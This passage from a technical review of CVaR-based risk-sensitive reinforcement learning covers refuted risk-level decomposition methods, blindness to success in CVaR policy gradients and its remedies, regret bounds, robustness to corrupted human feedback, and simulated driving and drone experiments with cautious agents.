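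No policy has a CVaR of 4. The adversary can bring the sure 0 down to its true score only by putting all the probability on State 1, but the method then lets the agent switch to the gamble, which averages 40 there. The adversary can bring the gamble down to −14 only by choosing 0.4, and the agent then switches to the sure 0. The adversary's best compromise is 0.6. This calculation uses exact risk levels, so a finer grid would not remove the error.

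The overestimate matters because the method can also choose the wrong policy. Hau and colleagues give another problem, with three actions, in which the method computes a CVaR of 100 at α = 0.5. The actions it selects have a true CVaR of 0, while the action it rejects has a CVaR of 50. They show that changing the rewards can make the loss arbitrarily large and that the method can fail at any risk level strictly between 0 and 1.

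Hau and colleagues list later work that relied on the claim. Chapman and colleagues (2019), Stanko and Macek (2019), Rigter and colleagues (2021), and Ding and Feinberg (2022, 2023) proposed algorithms that were claimed or hypothesized to be optimal but are not. Jin and colleagues (2019) applied the method to planning the motion of an automated vehicle among human-driven cars.

The refutation shows that the method isn't guaranteed to find the best policy. It can still do so in many problems, so the refutation doesn't show that any particular vehicle plan was dangerous. When the calculated value is wrong, though, it makes the worst outcomes look better than they are.

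### What remains valid

Pflug and Pichler's formula is still correct for evaluating a fixed policy whose actions don't depend on the adversary's choice, and Hau and colleagues give a new proof of it. The rule a committed agent uses to update α also still holds, since the plan is already fixed when the agent applies it. Bäuerle and Ott's method is unaffected because it involves two maximizations and no adversary.

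For VaR, tracking the risk level as a state works even when the agent is optimizing its policy. The goal is to find the highest threshold that the return falls below with probability at most α. The agent chooses both its actions and how to divide this permitted probability of failure among the next states.

In the one-step problem with α = 0.25, for example, the agent can aim for 10 by allowing a 40% chance of failure in State 1 and none in State 2. The overall chance of failure is then 20%, which is within the limit. The gamble meets this target, so maximizing VaR selects it, with a VaR of 10 against 0 for the sure option. At the same α, CVaR is −38 for the gamble and 0 for the sure option. The risk-level method is therefore reliable for VaR, which ignores how bad the failures are.

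Even for VaR, Hau and colleagues had to correct an earlier method by Li, Zhong and Brandeau, because a quantile may not be unique. If a fair coin pays 0 or 1, every number from 0 to 1 is a median. Li and colleagues said they were maximizing the lowest such value, which is how this reference defines VaR, but their equations applied to the highest. To maximize the lowest value, the corrected method requires the total permitted probability of failure to be strictly below α.

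The risk-level method does worst with entropic value at risk (EVaR), where a 2022 method by Ni and Lai gives wrong values even for a fixed policy. Hau and colleagues show this with an example that has no decisions, only an equal chance of receiving 0 or 1. At α = 0.75, the method gives 0.33, but the true EVaR is about 0.14.

A safer method works for EVaR, because EVaR is defined as the maximum over θ of the entropic score minus a term that doesn't depend on the policy. One can therefore solve Howard and Matheson's recursion for each θ and then choose the best θ, as Bäuerle and Ott do with thresholds.

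### Why one policy can't serve every risk level

In *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, Godbout and Durand (2025) explain why the risk-level method goes wrong. A policy that chooses its action based on the current risk level can make it impossible to assign a correct level.

In State 1 of the one-step problem, the gamble has the higher CVaR at levels above 0.6, and the sure 0 has the higher CVaR below. Suppose the agent starts from α = 0.5 and chooses the action with the higher CVaR at State 1's level. If it takes the sure 0, the worst half of outcomes consists of all the visits to State 1, so the level there should be 1, where the gamble is better. If it gambles, the level should be 0.4, where the sure 0 is better. Neither action is consistent with the level it implies.

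Godbout and Durand prove that the method gives a policy's true CVaR when a consistent assignment of levels exists and overestimates it otherwise. The running total doesn't have this problem because it records rewards the agent has already received. By contrast, the agent uses the risk level to choose a policy, but the correct level depends on that policy.

Hau and colleagues also show that no algorithm can, in general, produce the single policy for every risk level that Chow and colleagues promised. In their three-action problem, the best policies for α = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all reach the same state with a risk level of 0.5, but each then takes a different action. A rule that depends only on the state and the current risk level can't reproduce all three.

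Godbout and Durand therefore advise training a separate policy for each risk level of interest. They still consider a variable that stays between 0 and 1 useful in practice, and they leave open whether an exact method of this kind exists for a single chosen risk level.

Their claim that Bäuerle and Ott's approach is also limited to one starting risk level at a time is true of a single run with one threshold. However, the 2026 Bellman operator calculates the best actions for all thresholds together. Each α then needs only its own starting threshold, so one calculation can cover every risk level.

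### Tail risk per period instead of per episode

Some systems, such as grid power storage or a factory machine, run indefinitely, and their owners may care more about bad days than about the total over the system's lifetime. *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies the CVaR of a single period's result once the system has settled into a steady state.

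This objective is easier to optimize because each period's reward counts separately, so the agent doesn't need a running total. For a fixed threshold $z$, one replaces each period's reward $r$ with $z - \max(z-r,\,0)/\alpha$ and solves an ordinary average-reward problem. If the probabilities are known, one can again do this for each $z$ and keep the policy with the highest average.

When an agent learns from experience, the right threshold changes with its policy, because that threshold is the VaR under the current policy. Wang and colleagues' algorithm updates the threshold, the action values and the policy at different speeds, using a single continuous run. They prove that if the policy comes close enough to a locally best one late enough in learning, it will settle there, though a better policy may exist elsewhere.

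A 2025 method by Rojas and Lee has a stronger guarantee, that it converges to the optimal CVaR, but it requires the agent to keep trying all actions in balanced proportions. In simulations of machine replacement and energy storage, Wang and colleagues' method came closer to the best CVaR on average and changed its preferred policy less often.

The long-run objective can't replace the CVaR of the total return, because it ignores the order of bad periods. A machine that loses 100 in 5% of weeks gets the same score whether those weeks are scattered or come five in a row, though only the run of five may bankrupt its owner. The objective is also unsuitable when crashes are fatal. If a crash ends the driving for good, every policy with a constant chance of crashing eventually crashes, so the steady state is the same for a careful driver as for a reckless one.

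## Simulation experiments on learning from the worst episodes

Exact methods for CVaR work only when the probabilities are known and the problem is fairly small. In larger problems, an agent has to learn from episodes it runs, usually in a simulator. A tail objective makes this harder because it depends on only a small share of those episodes, so the agent has to run more of them. Some of the extra episodes are unavoidable, since a smaller α always requires more. The rest are needed because the algorithms ignore successful episodes, and researchers have found several ways to reduce their number.

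### The CVaR policy gradient

A policy gradient method describes the policy by adjustable parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network. It runs a batch of $N$ episodes and then changes θ so that the actions in high-return episodes become more likely. Tamar and co-authors adapted this to CVaR in 2015. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, describe how the standard version works:

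1. Run $N$ episodes with the current policy and rank them by return.
2. Find the threshold $\hat q$, the α-quantile of the batch.
3. Keep the worst $\alpha N$ episodes and discard the others.
4. Change θ in the direction

$$\frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i:\,G_i \le \hat q} (G_i - \hat q)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t}),$$

where $G_i$ is the return of episode $i$ and $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$.

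No kept episode has a return above $\hat q$, so the factor $G_i - \hat q$ is never positive. The method therefore makes the actions in bad episodes less likely, which leaves more probability for the alternatives, but it never directly reinforces the actions in a good episode.

This works in the invented driving example. Suppose the learner makes 400 trips and follows closely on half of them, with two crashes. At α = 0.05 it keeps the worst 20 trips, which are the two crashes and 18 trips with a wide gap. The threshold is 4, the return for a wide gap, so those 18 trips contribute nothing. Each crash contributes −504/20 and makes close following less likely. But if only one close-following trip in a million ended in a crash, about one batch in 5,000 would contain a crash, and the learner would learn nothing from the others.

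The method has two drawbacks. At α = 0.05 it discards 95% of the episodes, and those include every success. Greenberg and colleagues call the second drawback "blindness to success".

### The Guarded Maze

Greenberg and colleagues demonstrate blindness to success in a simulated maze. The agent starts near the bottom and loses one point per step, up to 32 points. It earns 16 points for reaching the target. The short path crosses a zone where a guard is present in 20% of episodes and deducts a random number of points, 32 on average. A longer path avoids the zone.

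The toll averages 0.2 × 32 = 6.4 over all crossings, which is less than the penalty for the extra steps on the long path, so the short path has the higher mean return. But the worst 5% of crossings are the quarter of guarded crossings with the highest tolls, and those tolls average about 76. The long path therefore has the higher CVaR at α = 0.05.

The researchers trained each agent for 250 batches of 400 episodes. At first about 70% of episodes reached the target by the short path and about 10% by the long one. The CVaR policy gradient soon learned to avoid the guard, and by around the 15th batch up to half of the episodes took the long path. None of these long-path episodes was ever among the 20 used to update θ.

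After about ten batches, the 20 worst episodes were usually all ones in which the agent wandered without meeting the guard or finding the target. Each returned exactly −32, so $G_i - \hat q$ was zero for all of them and the gradient vanished. The policy still drifted for a while because the optimizer carried over momentum from earlier updates. By the 30th batch, about 90% of episodes ended in aimless wandering.

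| Agent | Mean return | CVaR at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral policy gradient | 4 | −63 |
| CVaR policy gradient | −32 | −32 |
| Greenberg and colleagues' method | 2 | −7 |

The CVaR policy gradient did beat the risk-neutral agent on average return in the worst 5% of episodes, scoring −32 against −63. But it lost 32 points in every episode because it avoided risk by not completing the task, and it missed a policy that was far better both in the worst 5% of episodes and on average across all episodes.

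### Why a flat tail stops learning

Greenberg and colleagues say that a policy has a tail barrier of width β if the worst β fraction of its returns are all equal. When β is larger than α, the kept episodes normally all have the same return, so the gradient is zero and the policy does not change. The next batch then comes from the same policy and normally gives a zero gradient again.

Learning can resume only if a batch happens to contain so few barrier episodes that a better one is among those kept. With $N$ = 400, α = 0.05 and β = 0.25, a batch contains 100 barrier episodes on average, and it would have to contain fewer than 20. Greenberg and colleagues prove that the probability of this happening at least once in $n$ training steps is at most

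$$n\,e^{-2N(\beta-\alpha)^2}.$$

For a million steps, these numbers give $10^6 \times e^{-32}$, which is below $10^{-7}$. The barrier in the maze was much wider, at β = 0.9.

The formula also shows why larger batches don't help. A larger $N$ makes the share of barrier episodes in a batch more predictable and a lucky batch less likely. But the bound isn't useful for barriers only slightly wider than α. At β = 0.1, with the other numbers unchanged, it exceeds 1 after eight steps.

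Tamar and co-authors' convergence guarantee doesn't rule out this failure, because it assumes that returns vary continuously, which isn't true in many tasks. Episodes that run out of time often get the same score whatever the agent did, and episodes that end in a fixed crash penalty may too.

### Starting risk-neutral and oversampling hard conditions

Greenberg and colleagues' remedy has two parts. The first is a schedule for the risk level, which starts at 1 and falls steadily to α over the first 80% of training. At the beginning, the optimizer learns from every episode, including those that take the long path.

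The other part is a sampler that makes difficult conditions more common. It starts with the true settings, a 20% chance of a guard and a mean toll of 32. After each batch, it moves the settings towards the conditions in the episodes with the lowest returns. A fifth of each batch still uses the original settings, in case different conditions become dangerous as the policy changes. The optimizer corrects for the oversampling by giving less weight to conditions that the sampler has made more common.

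Neither part worked on its own. With only the schedule, the agent learned the short path, which looks best while the risk level is near 1. By the time the risk level was low enough for the tolls to matter, the agent no longer tried the long path, so it couldn't learn to prefer it. Starting from a trained risk-neutral policy fails for the same reason. With the sampler alone, the optimizer still used only the worst 5% of episodes and continued to ignore the long path.

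The reason the combination works is less clear. If the weights corrected exactly for the oversampling, the agent would have the same objective at each stage with or without the sampler. The sampler must therefore help either by making the estimates less noisy or because the researchers limited the weights to between 1/5 and 5, which leaves hard conditions overrepresented and so makes the agent more cautious than the schedule alone would. Removing the whole sampler, as the researchers did, doesn't show which of these effects matters.

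In the maze, the combined method lowered mean return by 2 points and raised CVaR by 56 points. Greenberg and colleagues also tested it on driving and on a task in which an agent rents computer servers to handle user requests. In the server task, demand suddenly doubled about once every 72 episodes, and the risk level was 1%.

The standard CVaR policy gradient always rented eight servers. The risk-neutral agent usually rented four and the combined method five, and both added more when demand rose. The combined method's average cost in the worst 1% of episodes was 44% lower than the risk-neutral agent's. Its overall average cost was 7% higher than the risk-neutral agent's but 33% lower than the standard CVaR method's. Much of the standard method's extra average cost in this task therefore came from poor learning rather than risk aversion.

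The sampler needs some control over the training conditions. A simulator can provide this. A company collecting driving data can choose the roads and the hours, but it can't make pedestrians step into traffic more often.

### Mixtures, capped returns and quantile gradients

Other remedies do not change the environment. In 2024, Luo and colleagues proposed mixing a trained risk-neutral policy with an adjustable one, so that the agent has to learn only where caution requires a different action. This helps mainly when the cautious and risk-neutral choices agree in most states.

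Return capping, which Mead and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses the threshold formula for CVaR. With the threshold fixed at $q$, maximizing CVaR is the same as maximizing the mean of $\min(G, q)$, where any return above $q$ counts as $q$. This is an ordinary average-return problem, so training can use every episode.

Suppose the cap on returns in the Guarded Maze is −5 and the long path always returns at least that. The long path then scores −5 and wandering scores −32, so the optimizer can distinguish them. The short path returns about 10 before any toll, so it also scores −5 when no guard appears, but the tolls lower its average to about −9, which makes the long path best on average. The cap is hard to choose because it should be the VaR of the best policy, which the agent has not yet learned.

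*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) adds a second objective, the average VaR over all levels from 0 to α. CVaR equals this average, so the best policy stays the same. The added objective changes what the agent can learn from, because VaR can be calculated step by step when the state includes the risk level.

For each episode, Luo and Delage's algorithm draws a risk level between 0 and α and updates it as rewards arrive. It then raises the probability of an action if the return that followed was better than the current estimate of the quantile at that risk level, and lowers it otherwise. Successful episodes can therefore reinforce the actions that led to them.

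Luo and Delage compared these methods on three simulated tasks, with ten runs of each. One was a maze similar to the guarded maze. In the other two, the agent had to land a spacecraft or balance a pole on a cart. They added random rewards with a mean of zero to one side of the landing area or track, so a cautious agent should stay on the other side.

| Method | Maze (α = 0.1) | Landing (α = 0.2) | Balancing (α = 0.2) |
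|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR policy gradient | failed | slower to reach high returns | slow, but avoided the noisy side |
| Mixture of policies | not tested | slightly better than the CVaR policy gradient | faster than the CVaR policy gradient |
| Return capping | high returns, but not always the safe path | high returns, but less reliably on the quiet side | high returns, but didn't consistently avoid the noisy side |
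| Quantile gradients | quickly learned the safe path | nearly always on the quiet side | high returns, and avoided the noisy side |

The quantile method did best in all three tasks, but the comparison favored it in some ways. Luo and Delage implemented the rival methods themselves, with settings that differed from those in the original papers. They also used only 20 episodes per policy update, so the CVaR policy gradient kept two episodes per update in the maze and four in the other tasks. They have not proved that the quantile method converges from an arbitrary starting point.

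The landing and balancing tasks also show little about how much average return an agent gives up by being cautious. Their random rewards average zero, so avoiding them doesn't in itself lower the average return. A cautious agent can therefore earn as much on average as a risk-neutral one, which is often impossible when caution means driving more slowly or leaving a wider gap.

In *Predictive CVaR Q-Learning*, Kim and Min (2026) address blindness to success by varying the threshold. Their agent tracks how much of the threshold remains, as in Bäuerle and Ott's method, but starts each episode with a random threshold near its current best estimate. If the threshold is far above every possible return, minimizing the shortfall is the same as maximizing the mean. Higher thresholds therefore make the agent less risk-averse, so it tries strategies that a cautious agent never would.

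Kim and Min also estimate, at each step, the probability that the episode will end in the tail, and use it to assign credit to each reward. Their proofs assume that no single return has a positive probability, which excludes the flat tails that cause the worst blindness. In Luo and Delage's tests, an earlier policy gradient method by Kim and Min that uses similar predictions failed in both the maze and the landing task.

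### Learning the whole distribution

Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the whole distribution of returns for each action, so the agent can calculate a CVaR from the estimate. One common version represents the distribution with a fixed number of evenly spaced quantiles.

To estimate the 5% quantile, the learner starts from a guess and adjusts it after every observed return. A return above the guess raises it by 0.05 times a small step size, and a return below the guess lowers it by 0.95 times the step size. Downward moves are 19 times as large, so the guess settles where they are 19 times as rare, which is the point with 5% of returns below it. In a sequential problem, the learner can update before the episode ends by replacing the observed return with the next reward plus a randomly chosen quantile from its estimate for the next state.

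The spacing of the quantiles limits how rare an outcome this method can detect. With 50 quantiles, the lowest is at the 1% level. If close following in the driving example has a 0.5% crash probability, all 50 quantiles are 10 and the learned distribution contains no crash. Its mean and its CVaR at the 5% level are then both 10, while the true values are 7.45 and −41.

The estimates can also contradict each other, for example when the 5% quantile comes out higher than the 10% quantile. Luo and Delage prevent this by having the network output the lowest quantile and then a series of nonnegative increases.

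A less obvious error comes from the policy used to estimate returns. The distribution of returns after an action depends on what the agent does next, so an estimate made under a risk-neutral policy assumes risk-neutral choices later. Greenberg and colleagues tested this in the Guarded Maze with a standard quantile-based learner. When it maximized the mean, its mean return was 3 and its CVaR was −73, similar to the results of the risk-neutral policy gradient. When they trained it the same way but then had it choose actions by CVaR, its mean return fell to −32 and its CVaR rose to −39.

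Choosing actions by CVaR during training as well makes the learned return distribution match the policy. An agent trained this way had a mean and a CVaR of −32, the same as the CVaR policy gradient, because its policy still depended on the lowest returns. It accurately learned the distribution for a policy that rarely succeeds. An agent that applies the same α at every state also has the plan reversals that Gagne and Dayan describe for fixed CVaR.

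Nested CVaR has a further source of instability, which Wu, Lei and Huang (2026), in *Adaptive Finite-Budget Training for CVaR Risk-Aware Q-Learning*, examine in Bitcoin trading. Their learner estimates a threshold $y$ along with the value of each action. For an outcome $x$ below the threshold, the value moves towards

$$y - \frac{y-x}{\alpha}.$$

At α = 0.2 this equals $5x - 4y$, so an error of 1 in the threshold becomes an error of 4 in the target. At α = 0.05 the same error becomes 19. Wu and colleagues adjusted the step sizes during training and spread the early samples evenly over the actions. With 856,000 sampled transitions, these changes reduced the average inconsistency between the learned values from 1.22 to 0.19. Careful training can therefore remove much of the instability without changing the objective.

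### How many episodes a small α requires

Even an ideal algorithm needs more data when α is small. Consider two policies that return 0 on failure and 1 on success. The first fails in 5% of episodes and the second in 4%. At α = 0.05, the first has a CVaR of 0. The second has a CVaR of 0.2, because a fifth of its worst 5% of episodes are successes. The gap in CVaR is large, but to detect it the agent must distinguish a 5% failure rate from a 4% one. At the usual statistical standards (5% significance and 80% power), this takes about 6,700 episodes of each policy.

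Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, use a pair of this kind to prove a lower limit for every algorithm. They measure regret, which adds up, over all $K$ episodes of learning, how far the CVaR of the policy in use falls short of the best possible. Returns lie between 0 and 1. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, there are problems on which the expected regret of any algorithm is at least proportional to

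$$\sqrt{\frac{SAK}{\alpha}}.$$

Reducing α from 0.2 to 0.05 therefore doubles this limit and quadruples the number of episodes needed to bring the average regret per episode below a given level. Reducing α from 0.2 to 0.01 multiplies that number by 20.

Wang and colleagues also give an algorithm that comes close to the limit. It adds the remaining threshold to the state and gives a bonus to actions it has rarely tried, so it keeps exploring strategies that an overly cautious agent would abandon. This shows that blindness to success isn't inherent to CVaR. However, their general bound grows as $1/\alpha$. They prove the better rate of $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$ only for smoothly spread returns, which excludes returns concentrated at single values, such as a fixed penalty for a crash.

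Chen (2026), in *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI*, removes this condition for the same algorithm. The argument turns on the threshold $b$ that the algorithm selects. A threshold of 0 always scores 0, because returns can't be negative, so the selected threshold must score at least 0:

$$b - \frac{\text{estimated mean shortfall}}{\alpha} \ge 0.$$

The estimated mean shortfall is therefore at most $\alpha b$, which is at most α. A quantity between 0 and 1 can't have a variance larger than its mean, so the variance of the shortfall is also at most α, apart from estimation error. This holds whatever the shape of the distribution, and the small variance gives the better rate.

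The improvement applies to the part of the regret that dominates in the very long run. The remaining terms still grow as $1/\alpha$, and Chen gives conditions under which they become negligible. With 100 states, 4 actions, 50 steps and α = 0.05, these conditions require roughly 400 trillion episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. The theorem establishes how the difficulty grows with α, but not how many episodes a practical system needs. It also assumes that the rewards are known and the states are few enough to list.

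### The designer's tail

In a simulation, the designer decides what can go wrong, how often and how badly. The Guarded Maze contains one danger, and its settings determine whether caution is worthwhile. The designers set the average toll at 32. Judging from the measured returns, the path with the best mean differs from the path with the best 5% CVaR only if the average toll is between about 7 and 42. Below that range, the short path is better on both measures, and above it the long path is.

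The 32-point limit on step penalties also matters because it makes wandering better in the tail than meeting the guard. If the agent lost a point for each of the 160 steps in the longest possible episode, wandering would return −160 and be much worse than the short path. But the limit doesn't explain the whole failure. Luo and Delage's maze has an average reward of −1 per step and a limit of 100 steps, so running out of time is worse in the tail than taking the risky path. The CVaR policy gradient still failed there because the early episodes had a flat tail.

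Luo and Delage changed all three of their tasks so that cautious behavior would be easy to recognize. They left out two simulated walking robots because the agents could earn high returns while wandering near the starting point, which made it unclear what caution meant. They say that designing environments with practically relevant goals for a cautious agent is a difficult research problem.

The designer of a simulation chooses how often failures occur and how bad they are, so these experiments can test whether an algorithm finds the best policy for a known tail, but not whether the designer's choices match real failures. Oversampling the worst episodes also can't reveal a danger that the simulator leaves out.

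### Learning the reward from people

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models, infers a reward from people's choices between pairs of outputs instead of using one written by a designer. The left tail then depends on which outputs people see and how accurately they judge them.

Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, analyze how wrong human judgments affect CVaR. In each episode a person compares the agent's behavior with a fixed reference, and an adversary may reverse up to $C$ of the answers. Their algorithm gives less weight to comparisons involving behavior on which it has little data, because a false answer would do the most damage there.

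When the transition probabilities are known, the main part of their guarantee has the form

$$\frac{d}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{K}{\alpha}} + \frac{d\,C}{\kappa\,\alpha},$$

where $d$ is the number of features that determine the reward and κ measures how strongly people's choices respond to differences in reward. Reducing α from 1 to 0.05 multiplies the first term, the ordinary cost of learning, by about 4.5. It multiplies the second, the cost of false answers, by 20. The dual form of CVaR explains the difference, since it can multiply the weight of a bad episode by up to $1/\alpha$, and an error in judging that episode grows with it.

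In simulations with four kinds of attack, the algorithm had lower regret than a version without the weights. The theory assumes that the reward is linear in known features and that the number of false answers has a known limit. Ni and Lai cite earlier work that applies nested CVaR, quantiles and static CVaR to human feedback without false answers. They also cite work that adds risk measures to training on a fixed set of comparisons. Their results, which concern small decision problems, identify a danger for language models but do not measure its size.

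Rare failures would be a further obstacle. If a language model gave a seriously harmful answer once in 10,000 replies, about 4% of batches of 400 replies would contain one, and a person would then have to recognize it. Even if the person did, CVaR at the 5% level would give harmful answers little weight, as with very rare crashes, unless the inferred penalty for them was very large.

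## Simulated driving with risk-averse agents

A car can avoid nearly any crash by driving slower, keeping its distance or not setting off at all, so a test of a cautious driver means little unless it measures progress as well as crashes. The experiments below date from 2019 to 2023 and used small neural networks and simple traffic, so their crash rates are weak evidence about driverless cars now on the road. They do show how a tail objective changes driving and where it fails.

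### Following an erratic driver

In the Driving Game, which Greenberg and colleagues adapted from an earlier benchmark, an agent has to follow another car for 30 seconds as closely as possible without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds, the leading car randomly drives straight on, accelerates, decelerates, changes lanes or brakes hard. The probability of hard braking is 0.002 each time, so about 3.9% of episodes contain at least one such emergency. The agent sees the leading car's movements 0.7 seconds late and chooses an action twice a second.

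At a risk level of 1%, the standard CVaR policy gradient learns from only the four worst episodes in each training batch of 400, although about 16 contain an emergency brake. The driver it trained kept a needlessly large distance from the leader, and its average return in the worst 1% of episodes was lower than the risk-neutral driver's. A large distance doesn't guarantee high returns in the worst episodes, because the reward penalizes lagging behind whether or not the leader brakes.

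Greenberg and colleagues' method, with its falling risk level and oversampling of hard conditions, cut the average cost in the worst 1% of episodes by 28%. The car kept farther back than the risk-neutral one but closer than the standard CVaR one, and it used the accelerator and brake less often. It avoided all the rare accidents that the risk-neutral driver had. Removing either part of the method lowered both the mean and the CVaR, so poor learning again explains some of the loss in average performance that seemed to come from caution.

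The game's penalty for a collision is 5 for each time step in which the two cars overlap, while the weights on its other requirements, such as staying in lane, are between 0.05 and 1. A brief collision therefore adds about as much penalty as a short spell in the wrong lane. The 28% improvement is measured on this scale, on which a crash is not a grave failure.

### One driver with an adjustable risk level

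In *Worst Cases Policy Gradients*, Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov (2019) trained a single network that takes the risk level α as an input, so that a user can change α after training. They drew α at random at the start of each training episode and kept it fixed until the end. A second network estimated the mean and variance of the return for each action, and the driver chose actions by the CVaR of a normal distribution with that mean and variance.

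The simulations covered two maneuvers, a left turn across oncoming traffic and a merge onto a highway. The network controlled only the car's acceleration. The return was −50 for a crash and 0 for an unfinished maneuver. A finished maneuver had a higher return the sooner it ended, with a minimum of 10 for the turn and 5 for the merge.

Under the training conditions, the agents completed all of their test turns and merges without a crash at every setting from 0.02 to 0.3. So did deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), the risk-neutral method that Tang and colleagues extended. Differences appeared when they made the traffic denser and raised the other cars' top speed by up to 15 meters per second. The table pools their six altered versions of each maneuver, with 600 trials per entry. D4PG is a variant of DDPG that learns the whole distribution of returns but still maximizes the mean.

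| Driver | Turn: crashed | Turn: completed | Merge: crashed | Merge: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.02 | 0% | 100% | 0.2% | 4% |
| α = 0.1 | 0% | 100% | 0.2% | 7% |
| α = 0.3 | 0% | 100% | 0.3% | 50% |
| α = 0.6 | 1.3% | 99% | 1.5% | 84% |
| α = 1 | 19.8% | 80% | 12.2% | 84% |
| DDPG | 13.8% | 86% | 3.7% | 96% |
| D4PG | 3.0% | 97% | 10.3% | 90% |

In the turns, caution prevented crashes and the car still got across every time. In the merges, the most cautious agent almost never crashed, but only because it rarely tried to merge. Tang and colleagues say that their low settings keep the success rate high, but this is true only of the turns.

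DDPG is a fairer baseline than the α = 1 agent. Both should be risk-neutral, but the α = 1 agent crashed in 15% of turns even under the training conditions, where DDPG had no crashes. Comparing low-α agents with the α = 1 agent therefore exaggerates the benefit of risk aversion.

The settings may also be less extreme than labeled. For a normal distribution, CVaR equals the mean minus $\varphi(z_\alpha)/\alpha$ standard deviations, where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $z_\alpha$ is its α-quantile. The paper instead gives $\varphi(\alpha)/\Phi(\alpha)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution. This formula subtracts 0.80 standard deviations at α = 0 and 0.29 at α = 1. The correct formula subtracts those amounts at α = 0.5 and α = 0.84. If the software used the printed formula, no setting was extremely cautious or risk-neutral.

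Tang and colleagues had first tried to obtain a safer driver by raising the crash penalty to 1,000, but the agent often didn't attempt the maneuver. A very late merge earns about 5 and waiting earns 0, so with a penalty of 50 an agent maximizing the mean should merge if the crash probability is below 5/55, or 9%. With a penalty of 1,000, the limit falls to 0.5%. Maximizing a true CVaR at α = 0.02 with the penalty at 50 lowers it further, to 0.18%. A low α therefore doesn't fix the reluctance to merge that a large penalty causes, and the same reluctance appears in the merge results for altered traffic.

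The trained network was also tested, without retraining, in CARLA, a more detailed driving simulator. Lowering α from 1 to 0.2 reduced crashes from 42% to 0% in left turns and from 24% to 2% in merges. Completed merges rose from 76% to 83%. No other method was tested in CARLA, so the only comparison is with the weak α = 1 setting.

### Junctions with unknown driver types

A driver at a junction often can't tell whether an approaching car will give way. *Addressing Inherent Uncertainty* (Bernhard, Pollok and Knoll, 2019) simulates a T-junction where a car starts from a standstill and has to turn into a road where other drivers have right of way. In half of the episodes, all the other drivers are passive and brake if the car is in their lane. In the other half, they are all aggressive and don't brake for it. The car has information about how common each type is, but not about which type it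 has met.

The car trained to maximize its average return while learning the whole distribution of returns for each action. It used CVaR to choose actions only at test time, with α = 0.7. This is mild caution, since CVaR at this level weights a crash by at most 1.43 times its probability. Each combination of method and junction layout had 10,000 test runs.

Averaged over four layouts, CVaR reduced crashes from 1.68% to 0.70% and raised the crossing time from 5.16 to 6.19 seconds. Nearly all of the delay came from one layout, in which the car has to turn right into a platoon of vehicles. In that layout, CVaR reduced crashes from 1.15% to zero but raised the crossing time from 6.98 to 10.83 seconds. In the other three, it halved the crash rate and added about a tenth of a second to the crossing time.

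One recorded run shows how a cautious car can give up so little. At 1.2 seconds, the risk-neutral car chose the highest available acceleration and later crashed. The CVaR car chose a moderate acceleration at the same moment and avoided a crash by entering the road more gently, without waiting for the traffic to pass.

Bernhard and colleagues also trained and tested a car in traffic where every other driver was aggressive, so there was no uncertainty about driver types. CVaR still reduced the crash rate from 2.10% to 1.18%. The other drivers followed fixed rules in this test and the car could see all of them, so a perfect driver would have had no crashes. CVaR was partly compensating for errors in what the car had learned, and that benefit should shrink as training improves.

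### Gains in the tail and losses in progress

The table compares each cautious driver with its baseline. For the Driving Game and the junctions, the baseline is a risk-neutral driver. For the turns and merges in altered traffic, it is DDPG, and for CARLA, it is the same network at α = 1.

| Test | Change in the tail | Change in progress |
|---|---|---|
| Driving Game, α = 0.01 | average cost in the worst 1% down 28% | follows at a greater distance |
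| Turn in altered traffic, α = 0.3 | crashes 13.8% → 0% | completed 86% → 100% |
| Merge in altered traffic, α = 0.6 | crashes 3.7% → 1.5% | completed 96% → 84% |
| Merge in altered traffic, α = 0.02 | crashes 3.7% → 0.2% | completed 96% → 4% |
| CARLA turn, α = 0.2 | crashes 42% → 0% | completed 58% → 100% |
| CARLA merge, α = 0.2 | crashes 24% → 2% | completed 76% → 83% |
| Three junction layouts, α = 0.7 | crashes 1.86% → 0.93% | crossing time 4.56 → 4.65 s |
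| Platoon junction, α = 0.7 | crashes 1.15% → 0% | crossing time 6.98 → 10.83 s |

Safety and completion both improved in the altered turns and in CARLA. A car that crashes fails to arrive, so when the baseline crashes often, preventing crashes raises the completion rate even if the remaining trips take longer. Tang and colleagues found that maneuvers did take longer at lower settings, because the car waited for a wider gap.

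No policy can have a higher average return than the best risk-neutral policy for the same conditions. If a cautious driver beats a risk-neutral one on average as well as in the tail, the risk-neutral driver must have learned badly or met conditions that differ from its training. The turns in altered traffic are an example of the second, because DDPG never crashed in the traffic it had trained on and had trouble only after the traffic changed. These results are therefore better evidence that CVaR protects against a wrong model than that caution doesn't reduce average return.

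Learning the distribution of returns can help even when an agent isn't risk-averse. D4PG, which learns this distribution but maximizes its mean, crashed in 3.0% of the altered turns, compared with 13.8% for DDPG. But it did worse than DDPG in the merges.

### Changing the risk level along the way

No single value of α suited both turning and merging in Tang and colleagues' tests. At α = 0.3 the car completed every altered turn but only half of the altered merges. One response is to let α change during the trip.

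*Adaptive Risk-Tendency* (Liu, van Kampen and de Croon, 2023) adjusts the risk parameter α while a tiny drone tries to reach a goal among randomly placed obstacles. The drone detects obstacles with four lasers, each with a 4-meter range, so it sees only part of its surroundings. It learns the distribution of returns for each action, and at every step it calculates $U_t$, the average squared distance between the median return and the quantiles below it. The drone lowers α when $U_t$ rises and raises it when $U_t$ falls.

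The rule adjusts two weights by the change in $U$ at each step, but these changes add up to the difference between the current value and the first one. With the settings that Liu and colleagues used, and if the two weights start out equal, the rule reduces to

$$\alpha_t = 0.1 + \frac{0.9}{1 + e^{\,U_t - U_0}}.$$

The drone starts at α = 0.55, and a rise of 2 in $U$ lowers α to about 0.21. It never goes below 0.1.

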